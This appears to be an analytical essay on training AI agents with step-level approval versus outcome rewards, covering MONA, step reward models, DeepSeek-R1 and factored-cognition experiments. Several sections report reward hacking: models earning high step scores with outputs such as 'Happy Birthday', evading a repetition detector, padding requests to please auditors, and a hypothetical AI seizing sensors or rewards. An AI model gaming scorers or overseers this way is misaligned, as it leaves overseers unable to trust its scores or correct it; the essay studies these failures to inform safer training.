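When a supervisor penalizes an assistant for manipulating its users, the satisfaction those users report may fall. A near-zero loss of competence on GSM8K is therefore poor evidence about the loss in such a case.

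Outcome supervision also looks better in mathematics than it would in tasks where bad steps often succeed, because training on results discourages bad steps only where they tend to fail. The experiments probably understate both the drawbacks of step ratings and how much gaming they prevent.

Even in mathematics, right answers are not a reliable sign of sound reasoning. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2025) found many solutions by more recent models that reached the correct answer through unsound reasoning. In a "miracle step", the solution jumps to the correct result without a valid derivation. The researchers' tests link these jumps to shortcuts in which the model recalls the answer, in some cases because it has memorised it. A model that recalls the answer can get it right even when the steps it writes are nonsense.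 Yuan and colleagues conclude that scoring final answers leads people to substantially overestimate how well models reason.

### DeepSeek drops the step scorer

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, and published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason from reinforcement learning alone. It wrote 16 attempts at each question. A simple program gave each attempt one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the right markers, regardless of what the reasoning contained. Training then favoured attempts that scored above their group's average.

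On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It learned to write longer solutions, recheck earlier steps and try other approaches without being shown how. The researchers had skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate human solutions because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what it explored.

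DeepSeek's researchers tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution, early in the R1 project and gave three reasons for abandoning them. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labelling may work poorly and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, using a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it in response takes more computing power and complicates the whole process. They still found these models good for ranking finished solutions, the use Lightman and colleagues had tested, but in large-scale training the benefits were small compared with the extra computation.

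This is a capable team's account of its experience, given in one paragraph without scores, and the team says it doesn't mean that process reward models can't work. The objection about gaming also applies to learned scorers that judge outcomes. DeepSeek rejected those for reasoning tasks on the same grounds and instead used a program that checked answers against a key.

DeepSeek had the same trouble with rewarding outcomes when there was no answer key. R1 also had to be helpful in ordinary conversation, which no program can check, so the team used learned reward models that scored whole responses. They used these models in only the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because they had found that more training on them could lead R1 to game the scores. R1 is therefore good evidence for training on results that a program can check, but weak evidence about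 which method is better for results that nobody can check.

R1 also provides a small measurement of the performance lost by supervising how a model reasons. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the researchers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance, which the researchers accepted because people preferred the result.

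Training on checkable answers spread quickly. A year later, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Save the Good Prefix* that most reinforcement learning methods for reasoning still relied on rewards for the outcome. They see a drawback in these rewards, because a solution that goes wrong near the end gets no credit for its correct beginning. But they also say that the scores from process reward models are often noisy and hard to evaluate. Recent tests of these models focus on whether they can find the first incorrect step, which can be judged more objectively.

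*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (June 2026) says DeepSeek made its choice mainly because programs can check mathematics and code. It also suggests that rewards for each step might have prevented R1-Zero from learning to correct itself, since a model can't practise recovering from mistakes if training punishes every mistake immediately. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact and is not based on a comparison. For subjective work such as creative writing, the guide says that rewarding only outcomes may not be enough.

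### How models game a learned step scorer

Cheng and colleagues give the most detailed account of such gaming. Their training collapsed when they added up the step ratings and recovered when they used the lowest rating instead. They built their step scorer from the 800,000 labels that Lightman and colleagues released. When the scorer chose among 1,024 solutions by another model, it got 62.6% of MATH problems right, against 57.4% for the most common answer. The scorer was useful for choosing among solutions, but models still learned to game it when they trained on its scores.

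In one of the three forms of gaming, the model wrote preliminary thinking and left out the solution. Another form appeared when the researchers changed the baseline in a way that penalised solutions with more steps. The model learned to put everything into a single step, which defeated the purpose of rating steps.

The third form was the most persistent. The model stopped attempting the problem and wrote "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday", or nothing. The scorer rated these outputs highly because it processed text from left to right and could not take into account that no solution would follow. In the main experiment, this began at update 270, when the step scores rose and the share of correct answers fell sharply. It happened in every run that relied on the step scorer alone.

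Short-sighted training would not have helped with this, because "Happy Birthday" is a single step and earned its high score immediately. A human rater would have marked it down without seeing any results. The scorer judged badly, and the safety argument that gaming within one step is easier to catch relies on the scorer judging well.

Before the gaming set in, the step scorer taught the models about as much as the answer key did. Cheng and colleagues trained three models in three ways and averaged their accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

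| Starting model | Before training | Step scorer only | Answer key only | Step scorer, plus answers to a tenth of the problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The models trained with the step scorer also learned faster, matching the accuracy of answer-key training on MATH problems with about 30% as many updates. On these figures, supervising steps did not reduce the models' competence.

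But each figure is for the best version saved during the run. The researchers needed correct answers to pick that version and to notice that later ones had started producing birthday greetings. A developer who trained on step scores because nobody could check the results would have seen only that the scores were still going up.

Adding a few real answers made training more stable, and the mixed method did best with all three models. Its 53.3% average is less impressive than it looks, because most of the advantage came from one benchmark, where it scored 82.5% and the other two methods scored 60%. On the remaining four, the mixed method averaged 46.0%, the step scorer 45.4% and the answer key 45.3%.

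Training could also fail when the reward combined step scores with a check against an answer key. In one such run, which gave the step scores double weight, the model began to write long, highly repetitive solutions that the answer checker passed as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried giving no reward to solutions that a repetition detector flagged, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

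### How much a final answer can teach

Experience with particular models can't settle whether outcome feedback is inherently worse to learn from, because a better algorithm might learn more from the same data. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) addresses this question mathematically. It considers a fixed collection of past attempts, each H steps long, in which the learner sees every step but only the total reward for each attempt.

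The method fits a reward function for single steps so that the sums best match the recorded totals. The learner can then fill in the missing step rewards and use any algorithm that needs them. Errors could cancel within an attempt if one step's estimate is too high and a later one's is too low by the same amount. But an error that favoured one route to a situation over another would show up in the totals, because many attempts reach the same situation by different routes, and the same later steps get the same estimates whichever route came before.

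The number of attempts needed to estimate a strategy's total reward to within ε is at most about

n ≈ H³ × C × log(|R|) / ε²

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage: it is large if the strategy often takes steps that are rare in the data. Learning from step rewards also depends on C, so outcome feedback is harder by at most a power of the number of steps. That can still be a lot, since H³ is a million for a task of 100 steps, but it doesn't explode as tasks get longer. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

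The result depends on different attempts passing through the same situations. If a language model's situation is everything it has written so far, two solutions that differ in one word never share a situation after that word. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a related training method, that good coverage then means covering whole solutions, and C can grow exponentially with the length of the solution.

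Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that, under similar coverage conditions, outcome feedback is enough even for learners that collect their own data. But the paper also includes a two-step task in which the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with d, the number of features that determine the reward. With feedback on each step, the number grows only as d².

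Length itself is the subject of Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, which treats reasoning chains and factory production lines as the same mathematical problem. Suppose a good or bad step at time t leads to two different distributions of situations, and Δ² measures how different they are. Each later step blurs the difference, because a good start can go wrong and a bad one can recover. If at most a fraction η of the difference survives each step, then after the remaining H − t steps no more than

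η^(H−t) × Δ²

is left in the final results. The number of attempts needed to tell the good step from the bad one is roughly 1 divided by this, so it grows exponentially with the distance to the end.

With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and a million attempts, a learner can judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end. With η = 0.7, the limit is about 32. Doubling the number of attempts adds fewer than 7 steps in the first case and fewer than 2 in the second. Running many continuations from the same point helps little, because they tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.2, even 500 continuations provide only as much information as 5 independent ones.

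These results don't contradict Jia and colleagues', because Emadi considers long chains in which any step may fail, and C grows exponentially in such chains. Which result applies to a real agent depends on how often its attempts pass through similar situations and how quickly later steps blur earlier ones. Emadi confirmed the predicted decay in small artificial chains, where η is known, but η isn't yet known for an agent that writes software or reviews medical studies.

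The decay also matters less for competence than it may seem, because an early step whose quality barely shows in the final results barely affected the chance of success. At the 110-step limit in Emadi's example, the formula implies that taking a good step instead of a bad one changes the success rate by at most 0.05 percentage points. The effects of many such steps could add up, but a developer who cares only about final results loses little by misjudging any one of them. The loss is greater for a developer who needs the steps themselves to be right, as with a proof that other people will build on or an agent that must not break the law in reaching a good result.

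Such a developer wouldn't have to rate every step. A rating partway through a task shortens the distance over which the information fades, and if it fades at a constant rate, evenly spaced ratings work best. For a 200-step task with the numbers above, one rating halfway would be enough when η = 0.9, and six when η = 0.7. The calculation assumes the ratings are correct and the agent isn't learning to fool the rater.

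## Good actions the supervisor cannot foresee

An annotator can usually tell whether a step in a school arithmetic problem is right by reading it. In many other jobs, nobody can tell that a step is good until later. An agent trained on approval will learn such a step only if its supervisor recognises in advance that it is useful. Ngo's case against short-sighted training began with this disadvantage.

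Suppose an agent sends an email, and the supervisor can't tell whether it was a good one. Under ordinary training, the supervisor can give a reward of zero and wait. If the reply shows that the email worked, the supervisor rewards the agent then, and the training algorithm assigns some of the credit to the email, so the supervisor never has to judge the email itself. Under short-sighted training, the supervisor has to rate the email before any reply arrives. They would also have to judge a speech from the draft and a startup idea before anyone had tried it.

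The supervisor therefore has to understand in advance every method they want the agent to learn. Ngo compares this with AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players. Its developers only needed a rule for deciding who had won. Ngo thinks that if they had first needed to understand the advantages of each move, the program would have arrived years or decades later.

The objection is weaker for very long plans. Nobody can wait decades to reward an agent, so training an agent on such plans depends on someone's predictions. The objection also matters less for an agent that only proposes ideas, such as scientific theories, than for one that acts. Ngo was mainly thinking of tasks whose results arrive within minutes or months, or that developers can simulate easily.

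### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol first looked like a blunder to top players, who understood after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to get from MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised humans. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, quotes expert players who said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for playing like AlphaGo.

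The obstacle is the supervisor's limited knowledge, not the agent's short credit horizon. If the approval for each move equalled the true chance of winning after it, an agent with a credit horizon of one step would play Move 37. But the experts watching the game didn't know that chance, so their ratings would have taught the agent to avoid the move.

Go is also an unusually good case for training on results, because the rules define winning exactly. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the score might be faulty, a high-scoring strategy that nobody understands could be either a good one that humans never discovered or a bad one that leads to situations so unfamiliar that the score no longer means much. They don't think people can reliably notice this question, let alone answer it. A developer who trains on results to get more moves like Move 37 will have to accept some bad strategies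 that look just as impressive.

### Questions the agent may not need to ask

Byrnes thinks approval works especially badly for steps meant to find something out. In one of his examples, an agent designing a cheaper lidar proposes to spend $225 on ANSI Z136.1, the American standard for safe laser use. It explains that it isn't sure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for a certain kind of laser pulse.

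This purchase makes sense if the agent really is uncertain. But the agent may already know the answer from something else it has read, and may have learned that auditors like such requests.

The auditor can't reliably judge what the agent knows by asking whether they would be uncertain themselves. The agent remembers the whole project, while the auditor has more time to think about this one step and a lifetime of other experience, so either could have worked out something the other hasn't.

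Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a mistake about the limit would force a redesign costing $10,000. If the agent has a 40% chance of being wrong, the $225 document saves an average of $4,000. If the chance is 0.1%, it saves an average of $10. The proposal reads the same in both cases, so it gets the same rating, and training on these ratings can't teach the agent to buy the document only when it needs it. Training on results could teach this without anyone finding out what the agent knew, because unnecessary purchases would add $225 to the cost of the project and skipping a necessary one would often lead to a redesign.

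Byrnes concludes that a supervisor can at best train an agent to ask questions that look to the supervisor as though they might resolve the agent's doubts. His argument depends on nobody having a reliable way to read an agent's uncertainty from its internal workings. Such a method would solve the problem, because the supervisor could then reward honest reports.

Working things out is central to getting things done, and Byrnes thinks it is usually hard for other people to follow. He therefore expects the loss of competence to be "super high" for AI capable enough to transform society, and suspects that such an agent might achieve nothing significant. He allowed that the AI systems of the time might lose no competence, or even gain some, because they weren't very good at figuring things out or learning from their mistakes. These are judgements rather than measurements, and Byrnes worried that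 there were good counterarguments he hadn't tried hard enough to find.

### Tools that pay off later

Some steps give the agent no information at the time but make later steps possible, such as building a microscope or getting access to a dataset. *Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) proves that a planner with a limited horizon can lose an unlimited amount by ignoring the value of such steps. The paper is about how automated systems choose scientific experiments, not how developers train agents, but its planners resemble an agent with a short credit horizon and no approval to guide it.

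In their model, the planner has to answer a yes-or-no question with confidence 1 − ε at the lowest possible cost. At the start, both answers are equally likely. A weak test costs 1 and gives the right answer with probability (1 + γ)/2, which is barely better than a coin toss when γ is small. An exact test also costs 1, but the planner can run it only after building d + 1 tools in order, at a cost of c each. Building a tool always succeeds and reveals nothing about the answer.

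The planner scores each action only by its cost and by what it could observe within the next d steps, and it prefers any action that provides some information to one that provides none. The exact test is more than d steps away, so building the first tool appears to cost money and provide no information. The planner runs the weak test instead. It faces the same choice afterwards, so it never builds a tool.

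Building all the tools and running the exact test costs (d + 1)c + 1. Using only weak tests takes an average of at least

n = (1 − 2ε) × ln((1 − ε)/ε) / (γ × ln((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)))

tests. Suppose the planner looks one step ahead, each tool costs 3, and the required confidence is 95%. The two tools and the exact test cost 7 in total. If the weak test is right 51% of the time (γ = 0.02), the planner needs about 3,300 weak tests. If it is right 50.1% of the time, the planner needs about 330,000, while the better plan still costs 7. A planner that looked three steps ahead would solve this problem, but for any fixed horizon there is a similar problem with more tools that defeats it.

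The result depends on tools that reveal nothing by themselves and a weak test that uses a lot of the budget when relied on. Hassoon and Dredze designed the problem so that planning with a short horizon would fail, and they don't claim that real science often works this way. They also ran simulations in which planners had to work out part of a hidden circuit on a budget of 30. A planner that chose the most informative action per unit of budget failed in all 100 circuits and built no tools. Their own planner, which takes account of the tools it still needs, succeeded in all 100 and used an average of 9.2 units. When tests that used little of the budget revealed enough, the first planner also succeeded, and used less of the budget than theirs.

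The theorem covers only scores based on observations within the horizon, so it need not apply to far-sighted approval. In the example above, building the first tool costs 3 and leaves 4 to spend, a total of 7. Running a weak test costs 1 and leaves about 7, a total of about 8. If the supervisor rates steps by these totals, an agent with a credit horizon of one step will build the tool.

Hassoon and Dredze's planner uses a similar estimate of the remaining cost. When they removed the part about missing tools, the planner built nothing and failed in all 20 circuits they tried. But they had given the planner a complete map of which tools make which tests possible. They regard learning such a map from experience as a major requirement for using the planner outside constructed problems. Like the planner without its map, a supervisor who doesn't know what a tool is for has no reason to approve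 building it.

### A supervisor that learned from examples

Heath's learned supervisor for Camera Dropbox, which judged moves by what it had learned from past attempts, prevented gaming but left the agent much less competent than the perfect supervisor did. The two agents also had very different amounts of training:

| Supervisor | Training steps | Gaming | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 1,000,000 | 0.0% | 99.9% |
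| Learned (best run) | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with the learned supervisor must have failed in most of the remaining 88% of attempts. Its average return of −0.363 fits this, because an agent that makes all 50 moves without scoring gets −0.5.

Too little training could explain the whole loss. If a training step is one move in the gridworld, the best run covered only about 30 full-length attempts, and the longest, at 3,072 steps, about 60.

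The learned ratings may also have been too poor to teach the agent anything, as Heath acknowledges. In that case, the ratings would have suppressed gaming only because they suppressed everything else too. Training an agent with the perfect supervisor for the same 1,536 steps would help separate the two explanations. If that agent also failed most of the time, the learned ratings would not be the main problem.

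Heath thinks longer training might restore the agent's competence or bring the gaming back. Most of the settings had only one run, so chance may also have affected the figures. The 11.9% is therefore not a usable estimate of the effect of imperfect foresight on competence. Farquhar and colleagues tested noisy ratings in the same gridworld, and their results are better evidence that worse approval makes a short-sighted agent less competent. However, random noise is different from a supervisor's failure to understand why a step is useful.

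### Recognising a good step

A supervisor can recognise a good step that they would not have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues use this point to choose between two ways of giving approval. In the first, the supervisor imagines finishing the task themselves and approves only steps that would help them do it. This is one of the safest options, but it limits the agent to plans that the supervisor could carry out. In the second, which the researchers expect to be better in many cases, the supervisor estimates how useful a step will be if the agent carries on. Judging a plan is easier than producing and executing it, so the agent could become better at the task than its supervisor.

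How well this works depends on how often the supervisor is wrong. Suppose one proposal in 200 is excellent. A person who thinks of five proposals has about a 2.5% chance of including an excellent one. An agent that tries 1,000 during training will produce about five, which a supervisor who recognises them can reinforce. But if the supervisor also mistakes 1% of the other proposals for excellent ones, about ten bad proposals will get the same high rating, and two thirds of the proposals that training reinforces most strongly will be bad. To train the agent well, the supervisor has to make such mistakes less often than excellent proposals occur.

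Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI in 2023, argued that judging is easier than producing in many areas, including sports, consumer products, most jobs and academic research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), doubted this, arguing that judging a chess position takes nearly the same skill as finding a good move, and that growing an apple may be easier than knowing how it affects people's health. Leike had cited a finding that reviewers agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a research paper, a rate Mowshowitz called "pretty terrible". When two reviewers disagree, one of them must be wrong, so at least a ninth of their verdicts are mistaken.

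Several of Leike's examples also involve seeing results. Spectators know who won the match, and customers can try a product before they review it. These examples support the claim that results are easier to judge than to produce, but approval requires judging a step before its results arrive. Leike recognised this difference and left open whether judging code is still easier than writing it when the judge can't run it. Mowshowitz expects the answer to vary with the code. In Go, judging a move was much harder than judging the result. Experts who saw Move 37 misjudged it, although anyone who knows the rules can work out who won a game.

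With help from AI systems, supervisors could judge more than they could alone. Shah replied to Ngo that an agent can still find strategies no human has thought of, as long as a supervisor with enough help could have found them. Byrnes agrees that thorough audits with AI help would reduce the loss, but doubts they would remove it.

Whether it is safe to rely on a helper depends largely on how the helper learned to predict results. In Go, the obvious helper is a program like AlphaGo, trained on who won its games. Such a program could rate Move 37 highly, and relying on it would be safe because the score it learned from is sound. If the score is faulty, a helper trained to predict it may recommend actions that game it. Filan and Lindner saw this problem in using a prediction market's price as approval.

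### When the loss is worth bearing

Mowshowitz accepts that an agent loses much of its ability if its supervisors must understand everything it does. But organisations already accept this loss with people. He thinks they may lose most of the potential productivity of many of their most capable staff this way, and that they often decide the alternative would be worse.

Byrnes thinks the comparison with employees is misleading, because even lazy employees have to live with the consequences of their work, while a perfectly short-sighted agent would be indifferent to those consequences. A manager who approves a plan without fully understanding it can rely on the employee's interest in making it work, but a supervisor couldn't rely on the agent that way. The same approval rule could therefore reduce competence more with agents than with people.

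In comments that Mowshowitz reprints, Christiano wrote that developers who judge an AI's proposed actions easily lose competitiveness, because the AI learns things about the consequences that its supervisors don't know. Judging outcomes instead increases the risk that the AI will seize control of sensors or of the rewards. In 2023 Christiano thought that judging actions was about as competitive as judging outcomes in most domains, but that a gap in competitiveness could grow quickly. He also saw a large gap as a possible warning of deception, since it suggests that the AI understands things its supervisors don't.

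How much the loss matters also depends on what the agent is for. A participant in the discussion thread *linkpost introducing superalignment* expected Christiano's approach to sacrifice some competitiveness, but thought this would matter less for automated research on AI safety than for a product competing in a market.

Farquhar and colleagues say the decision depends on how much good and bad surprises matter and how likely the agent is to learn each kind. Suppose training on results would teach an agent 100 strategies that its supervisor can't follow. Of these, 95 are improvements worth 10 each, and five are failures that nobody notices in time. Giving up all 100 loses 950 in benefits, so it is worth doing only if the average failure would do more than 190 in harm. An agent that arranges web pages would probably never do that much. An agent that orders drugs for a hospital could, but a developer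 would struggle to estimate the total harm because hidden failures are hard to count.

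## Sound steps that add up to wrong work

A supervisor who understands every step can still train an agent whose work fails, because a step can be right in itself but wrong for the project. A supervisor who looks at one step at a time may have no way to notice this. Ought's plan to divide long tasks into separate parts is the most exposed to this problem.

### Four ways for the whole to fail

Small errors can accumulate. The research group EleutherAI had GPT-3, an early large language model, work out nested arithmetic expressions one step at a time. GPT-3 got 66% right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three, because a single wrong step spoils the answer. Working in steps was still much better than answering directly, which got 15%, 4% and 2% right.

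Adding up step ratings can hide the fact that the finished work is wrong. Emadi points out that an agent with 99% accuracy per step averages 99 correct steps out of 100, yet completes all 100 without a mistake only 37% of the time. One way of writing 100-step proofs might always make exactly one mistake, while another makes none half the time and four the other half. The first averages 99 correct steps and the second 98, so the first has the higher average total even though it never produces a valid proof.

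Steps can also be incompatible with each other. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, gave two coding agents separate copies of the same program. One agent replaced an invoice field in dollars with a renamed field in cents. The other wrote code that totaled invoices using the old field. Each agent's work looked correct by itself, and the two merged without a conflict, but the merged program was broken.

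Sometimes a requirement belongs to no subtask. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which one worker speeds up a price service by caching recent prices, and makes the existing update function delete outdated copies. Another worker, who can't see this change, adds a function that updates many prices at once in the database. When this function lowers a price from 100 to 80, the service still reports 100. Every update now has to clear the cache, but neither worker's instructions included this rule, which didn't exist until the first worker added the cache.

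Finally, someone may have divided the task wrongly. A team reviewing a heart drug might split the work into questions about cholesterol and answer each one well, when patients needed to know whether the drug prevents heart attacks. In programming, giving each agent its own files is a natural choice but often a poor one. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) found that files written at the same time often relied on incompatible assumptions about the data they exchanged. On one benchmark, this division cost 60% more than writing the files in sequence and raised the pass rate by only 3.2%. The paper's own method, which accounts for dependencies between files, improved quality, speed and cost together.

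Rating each step more carefully would reduce accumulated errors. It would do little about the invoices, the cache or the cholesterol review, where a rater could find no mistake by examining any step on its own.

### Twenty subtasks and 190 pairs

Suppose a task has twenty subtasks, and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.98. All twenty are right with probability 0.98²⁰ = 0.67. The subtasks also form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If each pair is compatible with probability 0.995, all of them are compatible with probability 0.995¹⁹⁰ = 0.39. The whole task then succeeds with probability 0.67 × 0.39 = 0.26, although a supervisor who checked each subtask separately would find 98% of them correct.

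The result depends heavily on how many pairs have to fit together:

| Subtasks | Pairs that must fit | All subtasks right | All pairs compatible | Whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 (every pair) | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 19 (each with the next) | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| 40 | 780 (every pair) | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 39 (each with the next) | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

Smaller steps are easier for a supervisor to judge, but halving their size doubles their number and roughly quadruples the number of pairs of steps. The rows for 40 subtasks exaggerate the loss, since smaller steps should fail less often and most pairs of distant steps would have little to do with each other. Still, a developer gains by dividing work at points where few things have to match, even if some of the resulting steps are harder to rate.

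The calculation assumes that these failures are independent. In practice they often cluster, because an agent that has misread the task will probably get several subtasks wrong in the same attempt. The estimate of 0.26 is therefore too low. If all the failures fell in the same few attempts, the task would succeed 98% of the time. The calculation also leaves out repairs, which would raise the success rate further.

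Multiplying success rates measured on isolated subtasks can overestimate how often an agent completes a whole job, because the agent may do worse at a subtask inside a larger job. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) combined between three and eight familiar web components in one task. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, succeeded 97% of the time with three components and 46% with eight. If each component carried the same independent risk of failure, it would have succeeded about 92% of the time with eight. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell from 85% to 19%, compared with the 65% expected under the same assumption.

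*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agents' failures, likewise reports that long runs go wrong faster than a constant error rate predicts. It suggests that agents are bad at noticing and undoing early mistakes. That would explain why mistakes turn into failures, but not why the first mistake would come sooner than expected.

### The auditor who hasn't done the project

Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* that a supervisor may be unable to judge even one step without knowing the whole project. In his example, an agent designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but the supervisor would need to understand a great deal about the design so far, as well as aerospace engineering and metallurgy, to know whether it is.

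Training pushes the agent towards whatever the auditor likes best, so the auditor has to be able to pick out the bolt email as the only one of 1,000 or even 1,000,000 similar-looking proposals that advances the project, not just confirm that it's good. Byrnes thinks this could be about as hard as redoing the project up to that point. If the audits are easier than that, he expects the project to go much worse than if the supervisor had done it herself.

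Experts misjudged Move 37 because they didn't know enough about Go. Here, even a metallurgist who knows everything about tempering might not know whether it matters for this aeroplane, because that requires knowing about the project.

An AI auditor could read the agent's full record before each audit, which should take much less effort than redoing the work. This helps only to the extent that the record contains what the agent has learned, and Byrnes expects a lot of that to be unwritten intuition. One in a million is also a very demanding standard, suited to an agent that searches widely for proposals that merely look good. A lower standard would be enough for an agent that already makes mostly useful proposals and learns from a handful of alternatives at each audit.

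### Programmers in relay and judges with one step each

Ought's Factored Cognition project tested whether people need to know the whole problem to help solve it. Ought (2018) described its aim as answering difficult questions by splitting the thinking into small pieces for workers "who don't know the big picture".

From September to November 2018, a group of 103 volunteer programmers took turns solving puzzles from the website Project Euler. The puzzles require both mathematical insight and working code. Each player had ten minutes before passing the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

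The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. Their 48 hours of work averaged only 72 minutes per puzzle, so many puzzles got no more time than one person might have needed. But the longest chain, in which 41 players worked for almost seven hours in total, also failed. One incorrect line of code was still there when the program reached the last player, because each player's ten minutes was hardly enough to understand the puzzle and the program and then find the bug.

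One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading them. This player made the most progress when the notes listed a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than solo work. Goldhaber added that the experiment showed little about factored cognition in general, because the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software could have caused the poor results.

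A later experiment by Ought (2020) is closer to step supervision because the participants judged work instead of doing it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, the whole argument failed.

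Ought analysed 49 of these arguments. With the cut-offs that worked best in hindsight, the verdicts were right 69% of the time. The judges accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Other cut-offs gave accuracy as low as 55%, not much better than guessing.

In a closer analysis with a different cut-off, nine false claims passed at every step. One problem was that judges who saw only a single step lacked context. For example, one false claim was that a film features high-school activists, and in the supporting quotations they were called "rich kids" and "slumming brats". It was clear from the whole review that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but this evidence was too scattered to fit into a short quotation. Judges also overlooked gaps in the evidence. Ought proposed smaller steps, better instructions and rebuttals in the experts'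 own words, but had not yet tested these remedies.

### Companies as evidence

In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth published what he called a deliberately one-sided rant, arguing that the relay had confirmed what anyone with experience of companies should have expected. His main target was Christiano's thought experiment in which a person has a short time to answer a question but can pass parts of it to helpers, who can pass parts to their own helpers, and so on without limit. Wentworth called this an infinite bureaucracy and saw no reason to expect it to work better than a finite one.

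Wentworth wrote that most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, but that coordination is still difficult. A lawyer who knows contracts and a business owner who knows what the business needs have every reason to combine their knowledge, but Wentworth expects them to produce a worse contract than an owner who also knows the law.

One commenter, drawing on experience in engineering teams, wrote that ten people can design a better device than one, but only because they constantly explain things to each other until each understands much of the others' work. For example, the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes to change an algorithm. If 100 people each did a tenth as much, the commenter expected the project to collapse, because nobody would understand the task well enough to notice such solutions.

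Critics of factoring accept that some work, such as production-line work, divides well. They object to relying on factoring for everything, because a single essential problem that nobody can divide would block the plan.

Shah defended the idea, despite having predicted before anyone played that relay teams would fail at one of the harder puzzles. Copies of a well-trained model could share a single aim, unlike employees, who have their own. Once developers had worked out a sophisticated way of cooperating, they could give it to every copy, whereas a company has to teach each person. The researcher Wei Dai similarly pointed out that economists attribute much of organisations' inefficiency to conflicting interests.

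Wentworth replied that startups of about 20 people still had plenty of coordination problems, even when most of those people wanted the same thing. Wentworth accepted that it is easier to give copies an elaborate method of cooperation, but thought that if the plan depended on this method, researchers should make it central to the plan and test it on people now.

### Copies of one model

Language models allow a more direct test because the workers can be copies of one another. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had two agents running the same model each add a different feature to the same program. The agents could message each other as they worked. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, leading models of late 2025, both features worked in the merged program in 25% of tasks. A single agent that built both features succeeded about twice as often. In a smaller experiment, success fell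 from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

So identical workers still coordinate badly if they have to improvise, which counts against the hope that removing office politics would be enough. But the agents had no carefully designed method of cooperation, so Shah's other argument remains open.

Xia and colleagues isolated failures that appear only when two changes are combined. They built 36 tasks around real functions in Django, a web framework, in which one change altered a function that the other relied on. They counted a clash only if a test passed with either change alone and failed with both. GPT-5.5 produced clashes in 105 of 108 runs.

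They also had an agent redo pairs of changes that Django's developers had reviewed and accepted. Only one of 834 runs produced a clash. An earlier count was higher, but nearly all of the apparent clashes came from changes that were faulty on their own or from inconsistent testing. Neither figure measures how often unreviewed parallel work clashes in practice, because the constructed tasks were designed to clash and review had probably made the real pairs compatible.

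A single model can also do each step correctly but fail when the steps are combined. *AgentCoMa* (2025) used questions that need one step of common sense and one of arithmetic. Models averaged 51% on the combined questions, a gap of 29% from their results on the separate steps. People without special training showed almost no gap. *STaD* (2026) found that some models seemed competent at every step in isolation but failed to apply those skills in context, while others lacked the basic skills.

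More recent coding agents do better. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with a main agent that could delegate parts of a program to subagents. On randomly chosen tasks, delegation raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. Unlike the pairs in *CooperBench*, these teams had a main agent that saw the whole task and could decide not to divide it.

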